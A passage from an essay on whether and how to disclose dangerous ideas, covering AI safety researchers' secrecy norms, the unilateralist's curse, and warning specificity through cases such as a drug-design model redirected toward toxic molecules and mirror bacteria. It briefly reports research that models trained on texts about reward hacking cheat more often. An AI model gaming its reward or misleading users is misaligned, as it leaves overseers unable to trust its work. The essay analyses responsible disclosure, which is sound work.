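3. **Is there direct evidence of this?** Good evidence includes the audience's own papers, job advertisements, purchases and public plans, such as Zhipu's. Total spending on AI is poor evidence about any particular capability.
4. **Does the audience believe it?** Jiang knew about generative AI and thought it could do little beyond repetitive work.
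5. **Has the audience already acted on it as far as it can?** If it lacks chips or money, a warning will probably add little. If it lacks conviction, as Google did in 2021, a warning could matter a great deal.
6. **Would the statement leave its beliefs about rivals and timing unchanged?** News that a competitor is ahead, or that progress will soon speed up, can hurry even an audience that knows everything else.

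The publisher should then ask the same questions of defenders, legislators and anyone else the warning is supposed to help. If they are also saturated, repeating the warning will achieve little, and it would be better to tell them what to do about the danger. The case for speaking is strongest when attackers or competitors are saturated and defenders are not. This is often true of software flaws that criminals already exploit, but usually not of a new and cheap way to misuse a freely available model, however much the world is spending on AI.

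## When AI safety researchers should keep capability ideas to themselves

AI safety researchers sometimes find ways to make AI more capable. A researcher studying why a model misleads its users might notice a cheaper way to train it, which the leading laboratories may not have thought of. Many safety researchers follow an informal norm against publicizing such ideas. They have debated the norm mainly on LessWrong and its more technical companion, the Alignment Forum. Some writers there call this kind of information an *exfohazard*, which *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* defines as information that does not harm the individual who knows it but becomes dangerous once many people do.

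Tamsin Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, gave one of the strictest versions of the norm. Leake thinks that making a superintelligence safe is much harder than building one, and that the people trying to build one far outnumber those trying to make it safe. Leake concludes that almost any insight about AI will help the builders more, so researchers should share insights only in private, with people they trust. Leake applies this even to published ideas, because further discussion makes people more aware of them. Calling an idea frightening doesn't help, because it suggests to readers that the idea is powerful, as American alarm about anthrax apparently did to Zawahiri.

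### How organizations wrote the norm down

The best-known written version of this policy came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

Soares explained the reasoning by comparing MIRI's insights to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed, which makes results more reliable without making any computer faster. People relied on probability theory to invent machine learning that can recognize a cat in a photograph, though the theory can't do this by itself. MIRI should publish its insights as widely as possible if they resembled interval arithmetic,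 but publishing might speed up dangerous AI if they resembled probability theory. It could take five or ten years to find out which comparison was right.

MIRI also had a psychological reason for secrecy. Its researchers reported that they had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Secrecy let them have an idea before judging its safety. This benefit is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the researchers' own impressions.

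Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, including less outside feedback, more difficulty recruiting and raising money, and less help for researchers elsewhere. MIRI made exceptions, such as letting Evan Hubinger keep his work public when he joined. In 2020 Soares reported that the secret research had largely failed. Outsiders had seen too little of it to say whether criticism could have improved it. MIRI has since turned to warning the public, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An organization can hide its methods and publicize the danger without contradicting itself, because telling readers that AI might kill everyone doesn't teach them how to build it.

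Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London, adopted more elaborate rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of general AI, and lists five examples. Three are code, a technique and a theory that help to train networks faster. The other two are the news that Conjecture is using a technique someone else has published, or is interested in one. These two are pure attention hazards, and the policy includes them because they would draw more attention to the technique.

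Conjecture sorts its projects into three levels of secrecy. Only people on a written list may know about a *secret* project, staff may discuss a *private* one with certain groups, and anyone may hear about a *public* one. A coordinator has access to everything and normally has to accept any request to make a new project secret. All members of a private project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree before it can become public. Conjecture keeps the lists short because leaks become more likely with every person added. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 21%, and even at 99% each it is 74%.

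These are sensible rules for handling a secret, but they give little help in deciding whether an idea is dangerous. Apart from the five examples, Conjecture leaves that decision to the coordinator and the head of each project.

Researchers disagree about which ideas are dangerous, so they also need a rule for what other people tell them. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes that if a colleague tells you something they consider hazardous, you should keep it to yourself even if you think the worry is absurd. Otherwise, people will confide only in those who already agree with them. The rule doesn't apply to ideas you already knew or later discover on your own. Without this exception, anyone could stop you from discussing common knowledge by calling it hazardous.

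One commenter suggested making the obligation temporary, so that someone who would have had the idea themselves within a week would only have to keep it secret for a week. This is fairer but harder to apply, since people are poor judges of what they would have thought of. Hearing the idea may also steer their research towards it, so that they believe they found it independently.

### Findings that help both safety and capability

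The hardest cases come from interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. A developer who understands a model well enough to detect deception may also understand it well enough to improve it. Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supported the field but argued that researchers should keep their work private once it could significantly advance capabilities. He guessed that nobody was close to that point and that secrecy would hinder a young field's growth. But he expected the field to stumble on serious capability gains before it understood enough to prevent a disaster. He recommended that researchers across organizations form a network, share findings freely within it, and promise not to use them to build more powerful AI.

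In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan thought the answer depended on the finding. Publishing another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk, while publishing a basic insight into how networks store information could lead to more efficient designs. They suggested starting with a private draft for a few trusted people and releasing the finding more widely only when it seemed safe, first in a forum post, then in a public preprint, and finally at a conference. They also warned that a record of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one will be safe, because a few publications probably do most of the good and most of the harm.

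Capability researchers greatly outnumber safety researchers, and both sides of the dispute over publication cite this in their favor. Opponents of publication, such as one commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study*, conclude that most people who use a published finding will use it to make AI more powerful. A participant in the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued for the other side that each finding makes a bigger difference to safety research because it is the smaller field.

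Suppose, for illustration, that safety researchers produce 100 useful insights a year and capability researchers produce 1,000. An insight equally useful to both adds 1% to a year of safety progress and 0.1% to a year of capability progress. It brings safety forward by nearly four days and dangerous AI forward by about nine hours, which is a good trade. The two effects become equal only if the insight is ten times as useful to capability research as to safety research.

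However, the researcher could instead share the idea only with a trusted circle. If the circle would get 80% of the safety benefit without leaking anything, publication adds only the remaining 20%, and the break-even ratio falls from ten to two. The case for openness is therefore much weaker for researchers who have a good private network, which most independent researchers lack.

Events since 2023 have made Soares's worry less pressing without refuting it. By July 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had moved away from the hope that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models, the kind of success Soares thought would be dangerous. Laboratories have also become more open about interpretability's commercial uses. In a 2025 public case for interpretability, Amodei mentioned explaining decisions when the law requires it and understanding what AI has learned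 about DNA and proteins. Companies therefore already know that interpretability is useful for more than safety. A researcher who says so again adds little, though companies could still learn something new from a specific finding.

### Reporting what models can already do

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, defended openness about a different kind of information. He wanted researchers to publish tests of AI agents, the results, and descriptions of what the agents did well and badly, even though this might attract investment. His main reasons were that people need to understand what AI can do if they are to manage its risks, and that he thought faster progress in this kind of agent was neutral or perhaps good for safety.

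A critic in the same discussion accepted Christiano's first reason but rejected his second, which depended partly on agents working in steps that people could read and check. The critic expected developers to use reinforcement learning to train agents on whole tasks instead, rewarding the result and leaving more of the reasoning inside the model. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the second reason looks weaker. The first has held up well because governments and rival laboratories cannot negotiate limits on progress that nobody has measured.

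A newer argument for silence is that AI models are trained on text from the internet. Hu and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on documents about reward hacking, in which an AI earns its reward by cheating at the task, could make the model more likely to cheat. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses whether people who think of a new way for AI to cause harm should therefore tell only those able to act on it. It also points out that this would make useful work harder for researchers outside the major organizations. Developers can filter such documents out of their training data. No filter catches everything, but this seems a better first step than asking everyone else to stop writing them.

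### The unilateralist's curse

When several people hold the same idea, the least cautious of them usually decides whether it becomes public. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. One of their examples is a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

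Suppose that 20 people have an idea that would do harm if it spread, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to share. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody makes one is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one person shares the idea is therefore about 64%, even if all 20 mean well.

The same arithmetic applies to wrongly suppressing a harmless, useful idea. If each of the 20 people has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking the idea dangerous, a rule that everyone must agree to share it will suppress it 64% of the time. The table compares four rules for the same 20 people. In the second row, each person who wants to share must first persuade a different outside reviewer, who is also wrong 5% of the time.

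| Who can release the idea | Chance a harmful idea gets out | Chance a harmless idea stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 64% | Almost 0% |
| Any one person with a reviewer's approval | 5% | Almost 0% |
| A majority | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Only all 20 together | Almost 0% | 64% |

The paper suggests several remedies. The group can discuss the decision before anyone acts, or its members can agree to follow a vote or a person they all trust. Someone who cannot consult the others can correct for the curse by treating the fact that nobody else has published as evidence that publishing is a mistake. Bidders at auctions make a similar correction, because the winner is often the person who most overestimated what the item was worth.

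Majority voting looks almost perfect in the table only because the mistakes are independent. People who read the same forum and learned from the same few teachers are likely to make the same mistakes. If all 20 people and their reviewers always made the same mistakes, a harmful idea would get out 5% of the time under every rule. A reviewer from outside the group is therefore more useful than another friend from the group.

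Asking for advice also spreads the idea. If the only person who has an idea consults 20 people, each with a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance of a leak is 64%. Asking one or two is much safer. The correction for other people's silence assumes that they considered the idea and held back. If they never thought of it, their silence is not evidence about whether it is dangerous.

Conjecture requires every member of a project to consent before a result is shared outside it. If a project has five members, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting, this rule would block a harmless result 23% of the time before any outsider saw it. That may be reasonable for a new training method, but it is a serious drawback for routine safety findings. One solution is to require everyone's consent only for the few projects that begin as secret, and to let a single reviewer clear the rest.

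### How much silence achieves

Keeping an idea secret only delays its use until somebody else finds it. Suppose a technique would speed up AI progress by 5%. If a laboratory would discover it anyway in six months, secrecy delays progress by about nine days. If the laboratory would find it in one month, the delay is a day and a half, which may not be worth losing any safety work for. The idea would become more valuable if governments or companies agreed to limit training, because an unpublished gain in efficiency could be a way around the limit.

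It is also hard to get anyone to try a new idea, as Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out in reply to Leake. Most ideas fail, every researcher already has a favourite, and laboratories mainly lack knowledge of which ideas are correct. An untested idea is therefore much less dangerous than the same idea with a graph showing that it works. This protection has probably weakened since Gao wrote in 2024. OpenAI's agents can now finish nearly half of its two- to four-hour research tasks unaided, so testing a stranger's suggestion takes less work. The same agents can presumably also suggest ideas, which shortens the time before a laboratory finds a given idea on its own.

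Gao's reply also counts against the common objection that nobody important reads the forums. He, Nanda and several Anthropic researchers have taken part in these debates. The size of the audience matters less than who is in it, since one engineer with access to a large cluster of chips is enough to act on an idea. Hobbhahn and Chan note that posts can also spread beyond the forums, and that a popular Twitter thread brought some of Nanda's work to academic researchers who might otherwise have missed it.

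Secrecy protects an idea much less well from governments. A commenter on *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards* doubted that any private site could keep out American, Russian or Chinese intelligence. If the commenter was right, the only outsiders to see researchers' secrets would be the most capable and dangerous ones. Conjecture accepted this limit and designed its policy to prevent accidental leaks, leaving espionage to later policies. Preventing accidental leaks is probably enough for a forum idea that no intelligence agency is looking for.

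Researchers who keep their ideas private lose outside criticism, which can seem minor until they need it. Interpretability shows how large this loss can be. One reply to Soares argued that people underestimate it because they imagine a single great insight that a small group could reach in private. If progress comes from software tools instead, it depends on thousands of users who report problems and make small fixes. The writer would accept AI arriving six months sooner in return for tools that let everyone look inside their models. Another reply warned that if cautious researchers withdraw, those still working openly will be the ones who expect no safety problems.

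The norm probably hinders newcomers most, because they are the least able to tell which of their ideas matter. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* later withdrew much of its support for secrecy, explaining that its author was too new to the field to judge what was hazardous. The author's determination never to advance capabilities, even indirectly, had also slowed their own progress. Nanda advises newcomers to worry much less, and Hobbhahn and Chan think a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to do much harm.

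Experts can also overestimate the danger. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, recalls that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure its theory of logical induction was safe before releasing it. The theory describes how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements and includes no practical engineering. Two years later, Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers weren't using it.

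### Ideas that laboratories took up

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of a laboratory using safety research to make a better product. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, largely for safety reasons, and OpenAI later used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. How much difference this made is debatable, and Christiano has argued that companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. The researchers also worked at the laboratories themselves, so keeping the idea off public forums would have changed nothing.

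A less famous case involves interpretability. Anthropic researchers described *induction heads*, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text. In December 2022, other researchers credited that work as an inspiration for H3, a design that replaces most of a model's attention mechanism. According to *Interpretability externalities case study*, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, while the computation needed for H3 grows only slightly faster than the length. Researchers later built on H3 to design Hyena, and they also credited the induction heads work as an inspiration.

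One commenter there said in 2023 that they knew of no real capability advance that had come from such work and lasted. That now looks doubtful, because H3 was a direct forerunner of Mamba, which Nvidia and IBM have since combined with attention in language models they have released. Still, this line of research began before the induction heads paper, which probably helped with one step. The finding also came from a laboratory's own published research.

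There is much less evidence about ideas from people outside the laboratories. The best candidate for an influential outsider is Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who argued in 2020 that simply making models larger would keep making them more capable. One participant in the Hobbhahn and Chan discussion had talked to several deep-learning researchers who called Gwern an influence. Another doubted that Gwern explained even 1% of the variation in progress. Both comments are impressions, and influencing how researchers think is different from giving them a technique to copy.

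These debates include no documented case of a laboratory adopting a technique that an independent safety researcher first posted on a forum. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because laboratories now publish few details of their methods, and anyone who knew of a good example might avoid drawing attention to it. But if forum posts had often led to large gains, former employees would probably have mentioned some by now. The record supports caution about sharing tested methods and basic discoveries about how models work, but gives little support to Leake's much broader silence.

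### Questions for someone holding such an idea

The order matters, because the early questions can settle the matter before anyone else has to hear the idea.

1. Did somebody tell you this in confidence? If so, and you didn't already know it, the decision belongs to them.
2. What would an engineer do differently after hearing it? If you can't describe a specific change to how a model is built, trained or used, the idea is probably safe to discuss.
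3. Is there evidence that it works? An untested hunch usually needs little protection. Decide who will see the results before you run an experiment, since good results will make the idea more dangerous.
4. Who knows it already, and how soon would others find it? If the leading laboratories are clearly using it, silence achieves little. If it is in print but widely ignored, your endorsement could be what gets it noticed.
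5. Is it worth much more to capability research than to safety research? A rough ratio is enough. If it is well above ten, publishing is hard to justify even without a private alternative.
6. What does one experienced person think? Choose someone outside your immediate circle who has handled similar decisions, and describe the type of idea before revealing the idea itself.
7. Have others had the idea and kept quiet? Find out why if you can do so discreetly. Unless you know something they don't, follow the group's decision even if you disagree with it.
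8. Would part of the idea, or a smaller audience, be enough? *We summarized the top info hazard articles* lists several options between publication and silence, including sharing only the useful part or telling only the people who could build defences.
9. When will you decide again? Set a date, and watch for signs that others are close to the same discovery. Once they publish it, your silence protects nothing, and any safety work you held back with it can come out.

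## How specific a public warning should be

A safety researcher with a risky idea can often tell just one colleague, but someone who discovers that an AI system is dangerous usually needs strangers to act, such as hospital managers, legislators and engineers at other companies, and has to decide how much to tell all of them. The *specificity* of a warning is how much detail it includes about the domain, the target, the size of the effect and the method.

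### A ladder of specificity

The table below describes an invented finding, that an AI model can break into hospital computer networks, in six increasingly specific ways.

| Rung | Example | Defenders gain | Policymakers gain | Attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General class of harm | "AI will make cyberattacks worse" | Almost nothing they can act on | A reason to follow the subject | Almost nothing |
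| Named domain | "AI will make attacks on hospitals worse" | A reason to review security | An idea of which regulator should act | A hint about where to look |
| Measured capability | "Our model broke into 12 of 20 test networks, up from 2 last year" | A basis for deciding how much to spend, and how soon | Evidence for a rule or a budget | Confidence that an attempt could succeed |
| Named target or weakness | "It usually got in through one brand of login software" | Knowledge of what to fix first | Little, unless they regulate or buy the product | A much shorter search |
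| Method | An explanation of how it got past the login | A way to design a fix | Almost nothing | Instructions for a skilled person |
| Working artefact | The program it used | A way to test the fix | Almost nothing | An attack that needs little skill |

Most defenders don't benefit from details beyond the measured capability. A hospital board that knows the success rate and how fast it is rising can decide whether to bring next year's security spending forward. Naming the login software helps only its maker and the hospitals that use it, and the publisher can often contact them privately. Even fewer people need the method or the program, mainly the engineers who write and test the fix. Policymakers rarely need more than the measurement, though some may want to see a live demonstration before they believe it.

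One exception is when a fix already exists and thousands of unknown customers have to install it, because naming the product in public may be the only way to reach them. Another is when defenders need the same detail that an attacker would copy. Lewis and colleagues describe a dispute that began in 2011, when researchers altered bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. Opponents of publication feared that the genetic sequences would help someone make a dangerous strain, while supporters wanted health agencies to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. An AI developer faces a similar problem if it wants to publish malicious prompts so that other companies can block them.

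Detailed warnings also require another term in the break-even model. Let g be the share by which the published details raise each attempt's chance of success. Expected harm then changes by the factor

A(1 + g)(1 − d),

where A is the growth in attempts and d is the cut in attackers' success that defenders achieve. Suppose that publishing a method increases attempts by half and makes each one twice as likely to succeed. Expected harm triples unless defenders respond, and they would have to cut the success rate by two-thirds just to get back to where they started.

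A more specific warning does not necessarily cause a larger increase in attempts. A startling success rate might attract more people than the name of an obscure login product, even though the success rate gives them less help. Publishers should therefore estimate A and g separately.

### A drug-design model and 40,000 toxic molecules

In 2020 a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to explain how someone might misuse its kind of AI. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, made software that normally avoids toxic molecules look for them instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 substances, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and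 many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX.

Urbina, Ekins and two experts on weapons control, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, described the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They published a measured capability and the general idea behind the method, but withheld the new molecules and much of the technical detail. They also chose not to make or test any of the substances, or to narrow the list to the most promising ones. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told *Scientific American* that they were right to stop there, because researchers who have shown that a threat exists should not push it further.

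According to Ekins's later slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the authors first censored their own draft, and the Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved it. The journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. After this five-month process, the journal accidentally released the article before telling the authors.

Ekins defended the decision soon afterwards in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* He argued that the data and software were already available to anyone, and that drug companies were under pressure to make and test whatever their models proposed, possibly without the ethical check that had stopped his own company. These companies were the main audience, and King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the article as a "wake-up call" for them. A chemist who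 had never considered misuse would probably have ignored a general remark about AI and weapons. The news that ordinary drug-design software could design weapons after a small change was much harder to ignore, which is a good reason to include the idea behind the method.

Ekins reports that people emailed to ask for the molecules, and that the company would never share them. The requests show that the publicity reached people interested in the dangerous part of the work, though they may have been curious chemists. Ekins also thought the article would have attracted less attention if it had not appeared during a war waged by a country with a reputation for using chemical weapons. The authors had much less control over how many people noticed the article than over what it disclosed.

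The article got officials' attention. Ekins lists a discussion with White House staff that same month, a telephone call from the FBI, and a talk to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. It is hard to tell whether these contacts made anyone safer. Ekins himself asks in his slides whether the work should have been done at all.

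Critics doubted that the danger was as great as it sounded. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, told Scientific American that in past programmes theoretical possibilities had repeatedly failed in practice. She considered new rules premature without evidence that the technology could readily help someone develop a weapon. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the threat an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already had enough chemical weapons. If making and delivering a weapon is the hard part, a longer list of candidates would help an attacker little.

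This is a strong objection to the number 40,000. It was the most memorable figure in the warning but one of the least informative, because it counts the candidates a search produced, whether or not anyone could make them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, concludes more narrowly that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model, but did not show that the molecules were toxic.

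But getting a better figure would have been dangerous. To answer Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the company would have had to work out which molecules a chemist could produce, and so create the list that an attacker would want. An authorized weapons laboratory could have examined a small sample in secret and let the authors publish only its overall conclusion. That would have given policymakers firmer evidence without making the public warning more specific.

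### Naming a line of research in order to stop it

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. *Mirror life* would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and natural predators, and so spread through the environment and infect many kinds of plants and animals. The warning had 38 authors in nine countries and came with a 300-page technical report, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute.

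The *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* argues explicitly for its own publication, in a passage reproduced in a forum discussion of the report. It acknowledges that release "inevitably draws attention to a potentially destructive scientific development" and that publicity is not always the best way to deal with a threat, but it cites two features of this threat as reasons to publish.

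The people most likely to create mirror bacteria did not intend any harm. Many academics had long hoped to create them, and several funders had supported early work. If nobody objected, the work would probably continue, and scientists might even make the bacteria hardier for ordinary laboratory reasons. A private warning could not have reached every scientist and funder who might contribute over the following decades.

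Malicious groups, however, could do little with the information. The authors estimated that success within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists and a large budget. If well-meaning scientists avoided developing a few critical components, the task would stay that hard for everyone else. The authors wanted the discussion to start early because ordinary progress in biology would gradually make the work easier.

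Most future attempts would have come from people who would stop once they understood the danger, so a warning could reduce attempts, giving an A below 1 in the break-even model. By contrast, a warning about fraud is unlikely to dissuade fraudsters. The case for naming a dangerous line of AI research is similarly strong if the people pursuing it are careful and have not noticed the danger, but weaker if they have noticed and, like Altman in 2015, think someone else will do it anyway.

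The basic idea was already public before the 2024 warning. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), given to a workshop on mirror biology, cites a 1992 letter in *Science* and a 2010 article in *Wired* that both mentioned the danger. The letter urged scientists to consider it in detail before starting. Neither seems to have discouraged the field much. The 2024 warning added a detailed analysis, the support of prominent biologists and a clear request that nobody create mirror bacteria.

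That request was risky because, to tell scientists what to avoid, the report had to identify the components that make the project difficult. A hostile state could use that information as a list of problems to solve. The risk was acceptable because the problems would take years to solve even for someone who knew what they were. This reasoning does not apply to publishing an AI technique that a competitor could copy in a week.

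The official response has been encouraging. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* reports that Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, and that the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting on the subject. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) judged that the risks of mirror organisms far outweighed the benefits. They were reassured that this debate, unlike the one over bird flu, had begun well before anyone did a dangerous experiment.

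It is too early to credit the warning with preventing anything. The year after it appeared, BBC Science Focus reported that technical obstacles still made a mirror cell impossible, so the warning has probably not yet led anyone to give up an experiment they could have done. A ban in some countries might also push the work to places with weaker rules, as one participant in the forum discussion feared.

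Another participant there noted a side benefit, which was that mirror life gave biosecurity experts a serious example they could discuss openly, when they often cannot describe the dangers that worry them most. Someone replied that some public examples already existed. The tactic still seems useful for AI. A company explaining why it restricts a model may be able to cite a well-known danger and share its newest finding only with the people who have to deal with it.

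### Too vague to use, or too useful to attackers

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that more than 100 companies signed in August 2026, warned of cyberattacks in general terms. It named whole domains at risk, such as hospitals and internet infrastructure. Criminals were already attacking all of these, so they probably learned little from the letter beyond the suggestion that defences would improve and they should hurry.

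The letter was also vague about what defenders should do. According to an Axios article that Pacifici quotes, it asked every organization to fix its "highest-risk weaknesses", security companies to share intelligence, and governments to fund cyber defence. It also asked AI companies to give defenders access to their most capable models during major incidents, along with "significant funding, training, and hands-on support". In Axios's summary, none of these requests came with a sum of money, a deadline or a way to check compliance.

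Such details would not have helped attackers. Each AI company could have promised, for example, to give small hospitals a certain amount of free model access by the end of the year, and then published how many had received it. A warning can be specific about the response while staying vague about the danger. The letter included no such commitments, perhaps because more than 100 organizations had to agree on the text. A broad coalition may still have helped security staff get their directors' attention, since the letter called for making cyber defence "an immediate leadership priority", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

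Two other official documents were more useful. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued their own letter on AI and cyberattacks. Gizmodo's *Top intel agencies say AI driven cyber catastrophes are imminent* reports that the agencies also described the threat in general terms, but told organizations to limit access to critical systems, install security updates promptly, strengthen identity checks and rehearse their response to a breach. A hospital can take these steps without any knowledge of AI.

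The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which The Next Web compared with the August letter, went further by setting legal deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours. They send both to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so defenders get the details without a general announcement.

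A 2005 study of the American milk supply had the opposite problem. *One Study, Two Paths* calls it one of the most contentious papers in the history of dual-use research, meaning research that someone could misapply to cause serious harm. The researchers wanted to show how to protect milk from deliberate poisoning, and in doing so they put a target, a poison, a quantity and an estimated death toll in one public document.

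Legislators could have used the death toll to justify new safety rules, and dairies needed to know which stage of production to protect, but hardly anyone outside the industry and its inspectors needed the whole analysis. One argument for publishing it in full is that other scientists cannot check a calculation without its numbers, and dairies may be reluctant to pay for protection based on a secret calculation. But a few independent reviewers could have checked it confidentially before the authors published a shorter version.

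Readers can also assemble a list of targets from several warnings that are harmless on their own. One report might name a weak product, another might list the hospitals that bought it, and a third might give the date by which the hospitals hope to replace it. A publisher should therefore check what is already public before deciding that one more detail is safe.

### What biosecurity guidance recommends

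Biologists have written more than most about how to disclose dangerous findings. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis and colleagues recommend that researchers anticipate dangerous results before starting work, compare how much the results would help good and bad actors, and disclose them in the way that most disadvantages the bad actors.

They compare a harmful project to a puzzle to help researchers anticipate which results will be dangerous. A piece of information is most hazardous if it is the hardest piece to find, and less so if many others are still missing. The hardest piece may be a practical skill that nobody has written down. When weighing how much a finding would help good and bad actors, they also consider the worst plausible outcome. Limited disclosure may be justified if a finding could at most help a small terrorist attack and disclosing it would speed up countermeasures,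 but disclosing a finding that could help cause a global pandemic has to meet a higher standard. When researchers are unsure how dangerous a finding is, they should lean towards caution.

One of the paper's examples shows how withholding details from a warning can backfire. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence to prevent copying, which also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. When a few laboratories later received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. The scientists had alerted potential attackers to an apparently untreatable poison while withholding what most defenders needed to discover that it was treatable.

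In a commentary on the later results, the microbiologist Paul Keim objected that it is unethical to hold back competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial motives. This objection, which Lewis and colleagues quote, is also relevant to AI companies. A company that announces an alarming capability and refuses to let anyone examine it may be acting responsibly, or it may be protecting an exaggerated claim. Giving a few independent evaluators access before the announcement would help show which is true without publishing the method.

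In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt puts more weight on review before an experiment begins. Esvelt discusses a team that built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially supplied DNA. Specialists already knew this was possible, but news reports explained the implications to everyone else. Earlier advice might have led the team to build a virus with no deadly relatives, or to publish its results on a vaccine without mentioning the virus's origin. Published information can thus become more specific, because a journalist may state plainly what a scientist left in technical language. AI chatbots can now do the same for any reader, so Lewis and colleagues' suggestion that jargon offers some protection is weaker now than when they made it.

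Esvelt favours secrecy only in some cases. Before describing a way to spread engineered genes through wild populations, Esvelt and colleagues consulted experts from several fields, who agreed that it would be hard to misuse because it works slowly and is easy to detect and reverse. The team then published openly and emphasized safeguards. For viruses that pose a greater danger, Esvelt proposes that companies selling DNA check orders against an encrypted list of hazardous sequences. Experts would contribute to the list without knowing each other's entries. Defenders could then use very specific information without having to read it. AI developers can similarly use automated filters to block known attacks without revealing them to users.

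Researchers may also be tempted to create a danger to warn about it. The horsepox team said it synthesized the virus partly to prove that this was possible. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* rejects that reason because it could justify creating almost any new pandemic risk. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) recommends going no further towards a real biological hazard than the warning requires. It also advises against publicly disclosing a flaw in the screening of DNA orders when no fix exists. Computer security researchers often publish a flaw after a fixed period to force a company to act, but some biological weaknesses may never have a fix.

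Advice written for AI is less developed on this point. Ekins offers ten recommendations for keeping generative AI from creating chemical threats, and most concern training or access, such as waiting lists for users. The only one about publication is that researchers should disclose that their work could have harmful uses, and it doesn't specify how much detail to give. The 2026 article by Imperiale and Casadevall, though written about biology, suggests that warnings should also specify exactly what is dangerous. They complain that using "gain of function" for both routine and dangerous experiments has caused years of confusion, and they want the debate on mirror life to distinguish single molecules, many of which are useful, from living organisms. A warning about "autonomous AI" could cause the same confusion if it does not specify whether it means an assistant that books flights or a system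 that can copy itself to other computers.

### One capability, three warnings

Suppose an AI developer finds that its unreleased voice model can pass banks' telephone identity checks. With permission from five banks, the developer makes 200 test calls. The model passes in 124 of them, or 62%, while the previous year's model passed in only 18. Most of the successes involve one company's voice-recognition product, which will take three months to fix. Criminals will probably have similar models in six months.

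The developer considers three public warnings:

1. **Named domain:** "AI is making telephone fraud against banks easier. Banks should review how they identify callers."
2. **Measured capability:** "In authorized tests at five banks, our model passed telephone identity checks in 62% of calls, up from 9% a year ago. Before moving money, banks should call customers back on a number they already have on file."
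3. **Named weakness:** the second warning, plus the name of the product that failed most often.

The following estimates are invented, but the developer could write down its own in the same form. The last row combines the second public warning with a private message to the product's maker and the banks that use it, which names the product.

| Choice | Growth in attempts | Help to each attempt (g) | Cut in success (d) | Change in expected harm |
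|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named domain | 2% | 0 | 3% | −1% |
| Measured capability | 10% | 0 | 30% | −23% |
| Named weakness | 50% | 20% | 40% | +8% |
| Measured capability, with the weakness shared privately | 10% | 0 | 40% | −34% |

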